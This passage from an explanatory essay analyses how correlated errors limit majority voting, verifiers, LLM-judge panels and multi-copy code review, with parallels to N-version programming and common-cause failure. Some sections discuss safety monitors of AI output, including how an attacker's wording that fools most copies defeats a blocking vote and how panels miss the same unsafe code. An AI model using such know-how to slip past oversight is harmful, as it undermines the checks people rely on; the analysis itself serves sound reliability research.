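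In the competent-or-blind model from the first section, one copy is right 76% of the time and a majority vote of a million copies is right 80% of the time. If the copies erred independently, the vote would be right almost 100% of the time, by Condorcet's theorem. In the other 20% of cases, the model has the blind spot and the vote is almost always wrong, while a single copy would be right one time in five.

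A majority vote can be reliable even when the copies' answers are correlated. Suppose θ, the chance that each copy is right, is either 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability. The intraclass correlation is then 0.12, so the effective number of copies never exceeds about 8. Nine independent voters with the same average accuracy, 75%, would produce a wrong majority about once in 20 votes. Yet a vote of 1,001 of these correlated copies is wrong at most about twice in a billion, because both possible values of θ are above one half. The effective number describes how much the proportion of correct votes varies, but the majority is right whenever that proportion is above one half.

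### A vote that improves and then gets worse

Adding votes can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. In one of Liu's examples, a model is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%. A single answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.600. The accuracy of a larger vote is the average of the majority's accuracy on the two types of question, with the same weights.

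| Votes | Right when θ = 0.8 | Right when θ = 0.3 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.628 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.607 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

(Even numbers are missing because a vote of four, with a coin toss to break ties, is exactly as accurate as a vote of three.)

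On every individual question, voting always pushes the same way, towards right or towards wrong. The overall figure turns around because the two types of question settle at different speeds. Two extra votes can only change the result if the existing vote is as close as it can be, with one side ahead by a single vote. Going from 2n+1 votes to 2n+3 therefore changes the accuracy on a question by

C(2n+1, n+1) × [θ(1−θ)]^(n+1) × (2θ−1),

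where the first factor counts the ways in which the vote can be that close. The last factor gives the direction of the change. The middle factor shrinks with every step, and it shrinks fastest for questions far from one half, where close votes soon become rare.

Here θ(1−θ) is 0.16 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones. Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 0.058 through the easier questions and lowers it by 0.034 through the harder ones. From five votes to seven, the gain and the loss are both about 0.015, with the loss slightly larger. From nine to eleven, the gain is 0.005 and the loss is 0.008. By then, the easier questions have gained most of what they can from voting, while extra votes still turn an occasional right majority on a harder question into a wrong one.

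The accuracy starts at the average of θ and ends at the proportion of questions with θ above one half. In this example, both are 0.6 by coincidence.

A model's accuracy on single answers therefore doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Liu constructs five populations of questions that all have a single-answer accuracy of 75%. In the first, the model is always right on two thirds of the questions and right 25% of the time on the rest, and voting lowers its accuracy towards 67%. In the second, it is always right on just under half and right 51% of the time on the rest. Voting raises its accuracy towards 100%, but so slowly that a few dozen votes give only a small part of the gain. In the third, the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, as with greedy decoding, so its accuracy stays at 75% for any number of votes. In the fourth, accuracy dips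 before it rises above 75%, and in the fifth it rises before it falls to 70%.

Researchers have seen such reversals in practice. Liu cites Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as they added votes.

### Why correlation does not determine the limit

The two-type population has a mean of 0.6 and an intraclass correlation of 0.25. An evaluator can estimate both numbers from pairs of answers, but they don't determine how good an unlimited vote is. That depends on which side of one half the values of θ lie, which can differ between populations with the same mean and correlation.

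Suppose a model is always wrong on 4% of questions, always right on 24%, and right about half the time on the remaining 72%. A majority vote over unlimited answers will be right on 96% of all questions if the model's success rate on that last group is 0.51, but on only 24% if it is 0.49. Single-answer accuracy barely differs between the two cases (0.61 and 0.59), and the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question rounds to 0.25 in both. A majority vote would need about 10,000 answers per question to reliably show the difference.

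These are nearly the extreme cases. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives the exact range of limits that a given mean and correlation allow. For a mean of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.25, the range is 0.24 to 0.96.

The same problem also appears in research on juries. Kaniovski (2008), in *An Invariance Result for Homogeneous Juries with Correlated Votes*, proved that a jury of any size can have voting patterns in which the pairwise correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy. Braha and de Aguiar describe later work in which he showed that juries with the same competence and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

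Analysts often assume a smooth distribution for θ, and that assumption can determine the answer. Aksu's simulations use a common model in which the sum of a bell-shaped shared factor and a bell-shaped private factor determines whether each copy is right. In that model θ can take any value between 0 and 1, so it always has some chance of being below one half, and the vote has a permanent error rate however weak the shared factor is. For copies that are right 76% of the time, that rate is about 1.3% if the shared factor accounts for a tenth of the underlying variance and about 13% if it accounts for four tenths. The model with θ at 0.6 or 0.9 has no permanent error rate, although its copies are correlated too. Choosing the bell-shaped model therefore means assuming that blind spots exist, and the shape of the curve determines how common they are.

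Bay and Yearick offer a rougher shortcut, which treats θ as normally distributed with the measured mean and variance. It predicts that the model's θ exceeds one half on about 21% of their 500 mathematics problems, and the measured figure was 20%. For Liu's two-type population, it predicts 66%, but the true figure is 60%. The shortcut works well when difficulty varies smoothly, but safety arguments usually concern the cluster of unusual cases that a smooth curve leaves out.

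### What two marked answers per question can show

The accuracy of a small vote is much easier to predict than the limit. Liu runs the model twice on each question in a set with known answers, and counts how often both answers are right, both are wrong, or exactly one is right. Many different distributions of θ would produce the same counts, so Liu finds the lowest and highest accuracy that any of them would give for any number of votes. For the two-type population, the accuracy of a vote of three must be between 0.582 and 0.672 (it is actually 0.624), while the range for an unlimited vote is 0.24 to 0.96.

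A vote of three is also certain to beat a single answer, whatever the distribution of θ, if single answers are right more than half the time and pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. A split pair shows that the model's answers to that question still vary, so voting can help. Two wrong answers suggest a question on which voting will do harm. If a population fails this test, the counts alone can't prove a gain, but voting may still help. The two-type population fails, with 36% of pairs split and 22% both wrong, yet a vote of three does help there.

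Liu tried this with three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks: judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings that Liu fixed beforehand and tested on fresh examples, two answers per example established that a vote of three would raise accuracy by at least 0.7 percentage points. Liu then collected a third answer on about a thousand of the examples and measured gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points. In another setting, with Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, the two answers differed on only about 0.6% of examples. The model nearly always made the same mistakes on both runs, and Liu could rule out a gain of more than half a point from a vote of three or five answers.

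Randomness can therefore be useful in voting. When Liu raised the temperature of a Llama model from 0.2 to 2.0, the model's single answers became less accurate, but voting over five answers went from lowering accuracy by 0.06 points to raising it by 2.57. In one comparison, a model that was 0.86 points behind another on single answers was 1.04 points ahead when each voted over five.

All these figures describe the questions in the test set. If an attacker chooses the questions instead, the proportion with θ below one half can be much higher. Suppose a company has nine copies of a model vote on whether to block a request. A wording that fools one copy 20% of the time will fool the majority only 2% of the time, but a wording that fools one copy 70% of the time will fool the majority 90% of the time. Voting reduces the success rate of wordings that fool one copy less than half the time and increases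 it for wordings that fool one copy more than half the time. An attacker who is free to keep trying needs to find only one wording of the second kind.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the usual rule, called self-consistency, is to return the most common answer among the copies. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of copies grows, the result converges to the answer the model is most likely to give, provided no other answer is equally likely. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of the vote therefore converges to the proportion on which the model's most likely answer is right.

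The right answer can be the most common one even if the model gives it less than half the time. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote will end up wrong. If its errors are split equally between two wrong answers, each gets 30% and the vote will end up right. Liu shows that the difference appears with as few as three votes, where accuracy is 0.352 in the first case and 0.424 in the second. With K possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, θ only has to exceed 1/K, so 26% is enough on a four-choice question.

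Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling on published logs of repeated answers. One set of logs has up to 10,000 answers per problem on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. For each model, they compared the accuracy of single answers and of the majority vote with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer right | Vote right | At least one answer right |
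|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Llama-3-8B produced the right answer at least once on nearly every GSM8K problem, but on about one problem in eight a wrong answer was more common. On MATH-500, the set of competition problems from the previous section, the accuracy of the majority vote leveled off near its ceiling of 0.45 after about 64 answers.

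Voting helped a good deal in all three rows. It cut Llama-3-8B's error rate from 23% to 13% and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 27% to 45%. The MATH-500 result is more surprising, because the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 percentage points came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its errors were so scattered that no single wrong answer got as many votes as the right one.

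All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the ceiling for current models. Still, the law of large numbers implies that any model that answers with separate seeds has a ceiling. A better model has a higher ceiling because its most common answer is right on more questions.

Scattered errors also can't help with many of the decisions that matter in a safety argument. Whether a piece of code is safe to run, or whether to allow a request, has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken copy votes for it and the threshold returns to one half. Even with open-ended questions, a shared misconception tends to lead copies to the same wrong answer. Errors are more likely to scatter when they are slips in a long calculation, which can go wrong in many places.

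### Outside checkers

The gap between 0.45 and 0.88 on MATH-500 consists of problems where the model produced the right answer but the vote didn't pick it. A checker that can recognise a right answer can pick it even when a wrong answer is more common. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, an operator can keep generating answers until it accepts one, and accuracy rises towards the coverage figure. On a question with θ = 0.2, a large vote is almost certain to be wrong, but a sound checker that recognises 80% of right answers would find one after about six attempts on average.

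Bay and Yearick mention a few fields with checkers of this kind or close to it. A proof assistant can check a formal proof, a test suite can check code, and an answer key can check a number. But a finite test suite can pass a faulty program, and most fields have nothing as good. A common substitute is a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Its accuracy usually falls between the vote's and a perfect checker's, and depends on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

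Aksu gives the arithmetic for imperfect checkers. If a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. This follows from Bayes's theorem, provided that, given whether the answer is right, the checker's errors are independent of how the answer was produced. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4. For a question with θ = 0.2, which a majority vote would get wrong, the odds start at 1 to 4. An answer that passes one check is right with probability 50%. That rises to 80% if it passes a second independent check and 94% if it passes a third.

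Checks can also take fewer calls than votes. In Aksu's example, a model that is right 55% of the time reaches 99.9% reliability after five such checks, which takes a few dozen calls, including the answers that fail and have to be replaced. Aksu estimates that voting would need about 1,400 answers to be as reliable, though that number comes from a cautious inequality and roughly 950 would be enough. The voting estimate also assumes that θ is 0.55 on every question, an assumption that fails for copies.

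Checks can also fail to be independent, and the odds multiply only if each check adds new evidence. Aksu proves that any number of checks of the same evidence can't together do better than the best possible decision based on that evidence, so running one test suite five times is no better than running it once. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may also accept the very wrong answers the model tends to give, and then β/α is close to 1 on the questions where the check matters most.

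An unsound checker also does badly when right answers are rare. If the model is right once in a hundred attempts, an answer that passes a single check with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 has only a 4% chance of being right. Even a perfect checker can't help when every attempt is wrong, and all 256 attempts were wrong on about 12% of the MATH-500 problems.

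## A panel of nine different models

When copies of a model make the same mistakes, the usual remedy is to use different models. Models from different companies have different weights and partly different training data, so one may be right where another is wrong. Developers now use panels of such models as judges to grade the output of AI systems by majority vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such a panel is. The nine judges came from seven model families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. ("A man is carrying a guitar case" and "The man is a musician" would probably count as neither, though some people would disagree.)

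The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each item. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of its three datasets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, use the task just described. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the label most of the 100 people chose.

### Two votes' worth of information

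Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. Putting this into the formula for the effective number gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18,

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

The average correlation is close to the 0.40 between different models in the prediction-market study described earlier, where two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.68. At those correlations, any number of runs of one model is equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent forecasters, and using different models instead raises that limit by about one, to 2.5.

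Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 items and wrong on about 0.04. In fact, all nine were right on 290 and wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5. It fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

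### The panel against its best member

Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. The table compares the real panel with this simulation and with the panel's best member. It includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

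| Percentage right | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

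The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires items with known answers, and Kohli picked it using the same items as the comparison. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. A panel is therefore useful to someone who can't tell which model is best, but the likely gain is a few points, which leaves it far below the simulation's 94%.

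More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, without an answer key. The other two methods, accuracy weights and correlation weights, used marked answers. Dawid–Skene and the accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulation. The correlation weights closed 21% of it on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

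Removing a judge sometimes helped more. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were closely correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

### Correlated errors across developers

Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while the average between families was 0.39. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

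In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger group of models and also found that models from different companies share errors. They measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters for voting because wrong votes are easier to outvote when they are spread across different answers. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

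Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared origin. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. Shared origin mattered more on the second leaderboard, where coming from the same company added about 7 points, having the same base architecture added about 8, and the same difference in accuracy added about 5. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than a panel of mediocre ones.

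A baseline that assumes models pick wrong options at random is easy to exceed, since some wrong options would tempt any reader. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each option. In an exploratory check, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

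In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen newer models on 305 four-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models, whose average score was 0.75. It lost to the other four partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. But unequal skill can't explain the whole loss, because fifteen independent models with these scores would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

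Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen people guessed at random on four-choice questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### What a single average correlation hides

Unlike copies of one model, different models have names and track records, so they are only roughly exchangeable. On MNLI, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge and GPT-4o-mini the least. Hiding the names and shuffling the votes would make the votes exchangeable, but it wouldn't provide the endless supply of judges that de Finetti's theorem requires. A tenth model would have its own training history and might resemble the first nine closely or hardly at all.

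The average correlation is still good enough for measuring how much the panel's vote share varies. As a check, Kohli used a second method that doesn't treat all pairs alike and got an effective number of 2.16 votes instead of 2.18. Predictions about larger panels are less certain. With an average correlation of 0.391, the formula has a ceiling of about 2.6 votes, which Kohli presents as a limit on any panel of current models. That claim is too strong because it assumes that other models would be as correlated with these nine as the nine are with each other. Among the nine, correlations ranged from 0.16 (Gemini and Llama 4 Scout) to 0.60, and the best choice of five judges had an effective number of 2.17, almost the same as the full panel's.

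An average correlation can also hide a difference between good cases and bad ones. Suppose a panel of nine judges reviews computer code, half of it safe and half unsafe. Each judge approves safe code with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In 30% of the unsafe code, the fault is one that all the judges tend to miss, and each approves the code with probability 0.95. In the rest, the fault is obvious, and each approves the code with probability 0.05. The correlation between judges is 0 on safe code and 0.78 on unsafe code. The average is 0.39, as in Kohli's panel.

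| Approvals out of nine | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Odds that the code is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.302 | 0.019 | 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.090 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.7 to 1 |

Unanimous approval here makes it more likely that the code is unsafe. Someone who knew each judge's approval rates but assumed independence would calculate odds of about 3,800 to 1 that it is safe.

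Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that this kind of reversal can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. They used a version of the bell-shaped model from the previous section to estimate the correlations between the hidden scores that determine the judges' votes.

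For openly available models from different families, the average correlation between scores was about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. (For judges who are wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.60 between scores means a correlation of about 0.41 between errors, which agrees well with Kohli.) The averages for good and bad cases were nearly equal, which suggests that reversals as stark as the one in the table are unusual. But the two correlations could differ for particular pairs of models, so an evaluator should measure them separately before relying on unanimity.

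### Faulty labels and ambiguous items

All these studies count an answer as an error when it differs from an answer key, and the key may be wrong. If a key had wrong labels on 5% of 1,000 items, nine perfect judges would all be marked wrong on the same 50 items, and their recorded errors would have a correlation of 1. Kohli found 51 items on which all nine models were marked wrong, and faulty labels could in principle explain every one of them.

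Ambiguous items probably explain some of the panel's errors. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of even half the annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so it is questionable to call such an answer a mistake.

But the correlation remains where the labels are much clearer. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the effective number was 2.67, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30. On RewardBench, whose answer key doesn't depend on a poll of annotators, the effective number was 1.99. When Kohli reversed the labels of the 28 items on which the annotators had tied, the effective number changed by at most 1.3%.

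Tasks with deliberately inserted faults provide better evidence because their labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. In half of Li and Hai's mathematics problems, the solution contained an inserted arithmetic error, and their faulty programs contained a change that made them fail an official test. Li and Hai still found substantial correlations wherever the votes varied enough to estimate them.

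The Colombian benchmark shows how much bad questions can affect a score. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions, which at most one model answered correctly. Two were about a document the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, one was about a disputed doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Removing all ten would raise the majority vote's score only from 84% to 87%, still more than four points behind the best model.

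The objection is stronger against the finding that accurate models agree more when they are wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Good models would agree on those items because they would all give the right answer. Kim and colleagues' measure can't separate this effect from shared misconceptions.

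Faulty labels also distort Kohli's comparison with people. Ten human labels per item had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the models. But the answer key is the majority opinion of those same people, so a misconception that most of them share counts as correct. The models' majority opinion doesn't set the key, so some of the difference comes from how Kohli defined an error.

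### Combining votes that are not independent

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if judges are independent given the right answer, the best rule for a two-way choice weights each judge's vote by log(x/(1−x)), where x is the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time counts for about as much as five who are right 60% of the time. The paper's method estimates these accuracies from how often the judges agree with one another, so it doesn't need an answer key.

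With four fairly strong models, these weights raised accuracy over majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets. The weighted vote narrowly beat the best single model on two of them and lost to it on the third, a general-knowledge exam. The weights correct for unequal skill but not for errors that judges share.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do account for shared errors, with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. If the true label is y, the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

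exp( Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. Each h_j reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and each W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent given the label. If the W_jk are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap between judges. If they differ between labels, the best rule also has to consider which pairs of judges voted yes together.

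Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a three-judge example in which assuming independence gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes, when the correct probability is 4%. The votes that cause this mistake occur only about once in 400 items, so its average effect is small, but a safety argument that relied on that one confident verdict would fail.

They also tried the method on real votes from six judges made by four developers. The judges decided whether a passage was relevant to a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. Majority voting was right 80%, 69% and 60% of the time on the three tasks. Weighting the votes as if the judges were independent raised this to 82%, 72% and 61%, and the full model reached 90%, 79% and 68%. The full model needed no answer key, but it needed the judges' votes on at least a thousand items per task.

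These gains are much larger than any in Kohli's table. The effective number describes only the variance of an equally weighted average, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from the full pattern of votes, although Kohli argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. It is unclear whether the method Balasubramanian and colleagues used would have helped Kohli's panel, because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different judges, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with other voting rules rather than with the best single judge.

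Li and Hai found a smaller benefit when they used dependence to decide how many approvals a panel should require. They chose each threshold using half of the items and tested it on the other half, with a range of penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Adjusting the threshold to the penalties while still assuming independence reduced the loss to 52.5, and modelling the dependence reduced it to 50.8. An operator who cares more about one kind of mistake should therefore adjust the threshold first, which gives most of the benefit and is much easier than modelling the dependence.

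The code-review example shows why modelling dependence can help greatly in some cases and not at all in others. With many more judges of the same kind, the share of approvals would settle at 80% for safe code, 95% for code with a hidden fault and 5% for code with an obvious fault. A majority vote would accept all the code with hidden faults. A rule that accepted code only when the share was close to 80% would make almost no mistakes, but someone would first have to discover this pattern from earlier cases. If the judges instead approved code with hidden faults 80% of the time, the same as safe code, no rule based only on their votes could distinguish the two.

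## Reviewers that miss the same faults

A panel of judges needs a majority, but a team of reviewers looking for faults in a program needs only one member to notice a bug for it to be fixed. Copies of a model cost little to run as reviewers, and the usual argument for running several is that if one misses 10% of faults, two will miss 10% of that 10%, or 1%, and three will miss 0.1%.

### Multiplying miss rates

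This calculation assumes that the faults the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second reviewer than faults in general. Suppose instead that the model has a blind spot covering 5% of faults, which every copy misses. Each copy misses any other fault with probability 0.0526, independently of the other copies. One copy still misses 10% overall, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. But the share of faults that three copies all miss is

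0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.0501,

or about 5.0%, some fifty times the 0.1% that the argument promised.

The first copy catches 90% of the faults. Half of the faults it misses are in the shared blind spot, so the second copy misses 53% of the remaining faults instead of 10%. Faults in the blind spot then make up 95% of what is left, so the third copy finds almost nothing.

In de Finetti's terms, θ is the chance that a copy of the model misses a particular fault. Given θ, n copies all miss it with probability θⁿ, so the expected share of faults that all n copies miss is the average of θⁿ. The multiplication argument instead raises the average of θ to the power n. The average of a power is never smaller than the power of the average, and for two or more copies they are equal only if θ is the same for every fault. Otherwise, multiplying miss rates underestimates the share of faults that all the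 copies miss.

Review still tolerates misses better than voting, because only one copy has to notice a fault. If each copy misses a fault 90% of the time, a majority vote would almost certainly overlook it, but 44 copies would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Review also raises more false alarms. If each copy wrongly flags 5% of sound programs, independently of the others, at least one of the 44 will flag about 90% of them.

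### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. Some safety-critical systems also used pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

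The case for these designs assumed that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

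Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

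The published counts also show how much redundancy helped. An average program failed 702 times in a million tests, and two programs picked at random failed together 13 times. If the vote fails whenever at least two programs fail on the same test, a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail about 37 times. That is 19 times less often than a single program, but if the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about 640 times less often.

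For two randomly chosen programs, the correlation between failures was only about 0.018, which most people would ignore. By the formula for the effective number, the 27 programs were worth about 18 independent ones. But the chance that two programs both fail is

p² + ρp(1−p),

and when p is very small, even a tiny ρ makes the second term much larger than the first. The effective number is therefore a poor guide to review, where the rare event of everyone failing together is what matters.

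About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

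The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the programmers had little work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others made. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters objected, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

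Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. But if one model writes every version, they all come from one set of weights instead of 27 people.

### Hard inputs and different methods

A year before the experiment appeared in print, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programmers who never speak to each other can produce programs that fail together. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. If a company picks N of these programmers at random, their programs fail independently on any given input, each with probability θ(x). But some inputs are harder than others. If Q describes how often each input occurs, the chance that all N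 programs fail on the next input is

∫ θ(x)^N dQ(x).

This is de Finetti's formula for a run of N yeses, with programs in place of copies and the difficulty of the input in place of the shared disposition. For two programs, the formula gives p² plus the variance of θ, so they fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult.

Shared faults can weaken a majority vote even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented populations, the average program fails on only 0.02% of inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A majority vote needs seventeen of these programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently. In another of their examples, the vote becomes more reliable up to seven programs and then gets worse as more are added. Liu later found the same reversal in votes by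 a language model.

Using copies replaces the population of programmers with one model. If 30% of programmers would make a certain mistake, a particular model may make it almost every time or almost never. The success rate of copies therefore tends to vary more from case to case than that of a mixed group of programmers, which makes copies fail together more often.

A company can also require the teams to use different methods, instead of only keeping them apart. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this forced diversity. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program written by method A and one written by method B both fail is

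p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose half of all faults are in arithmetic and half are in access permissions. Reviewer A misses 18% of arithmetic faults and 2% of permission faults, and reviewer B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. Two reviewers like A would both miss 1.64% of faults, and two independent reviewers would both miss 1%. A and B would both miss only 0.36%. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, found that the same is possible for hardware, where components can fail together because they share a harsh environment.

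An operator can try this with one model by telling one copy to check the arithmetic and another to check the permissions. It should work for faults that a copy misses only because it was checking something else. It won't help with faults that the model fails to recognise even when checking for them, and enough of those will make the covariance positive again.

### The beta factor

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is when several components fail together for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on these failures, and date the first guideline for modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. That same year, Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model still in use. Its single parameter, the beta factor (β), is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the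 components at once.

If each component fails with probability p, the shared cause strikes with probability γ = βp. Otherwise each component fails separately with some probability q, chosen so that the total is still p. The chance that n components all fail is then

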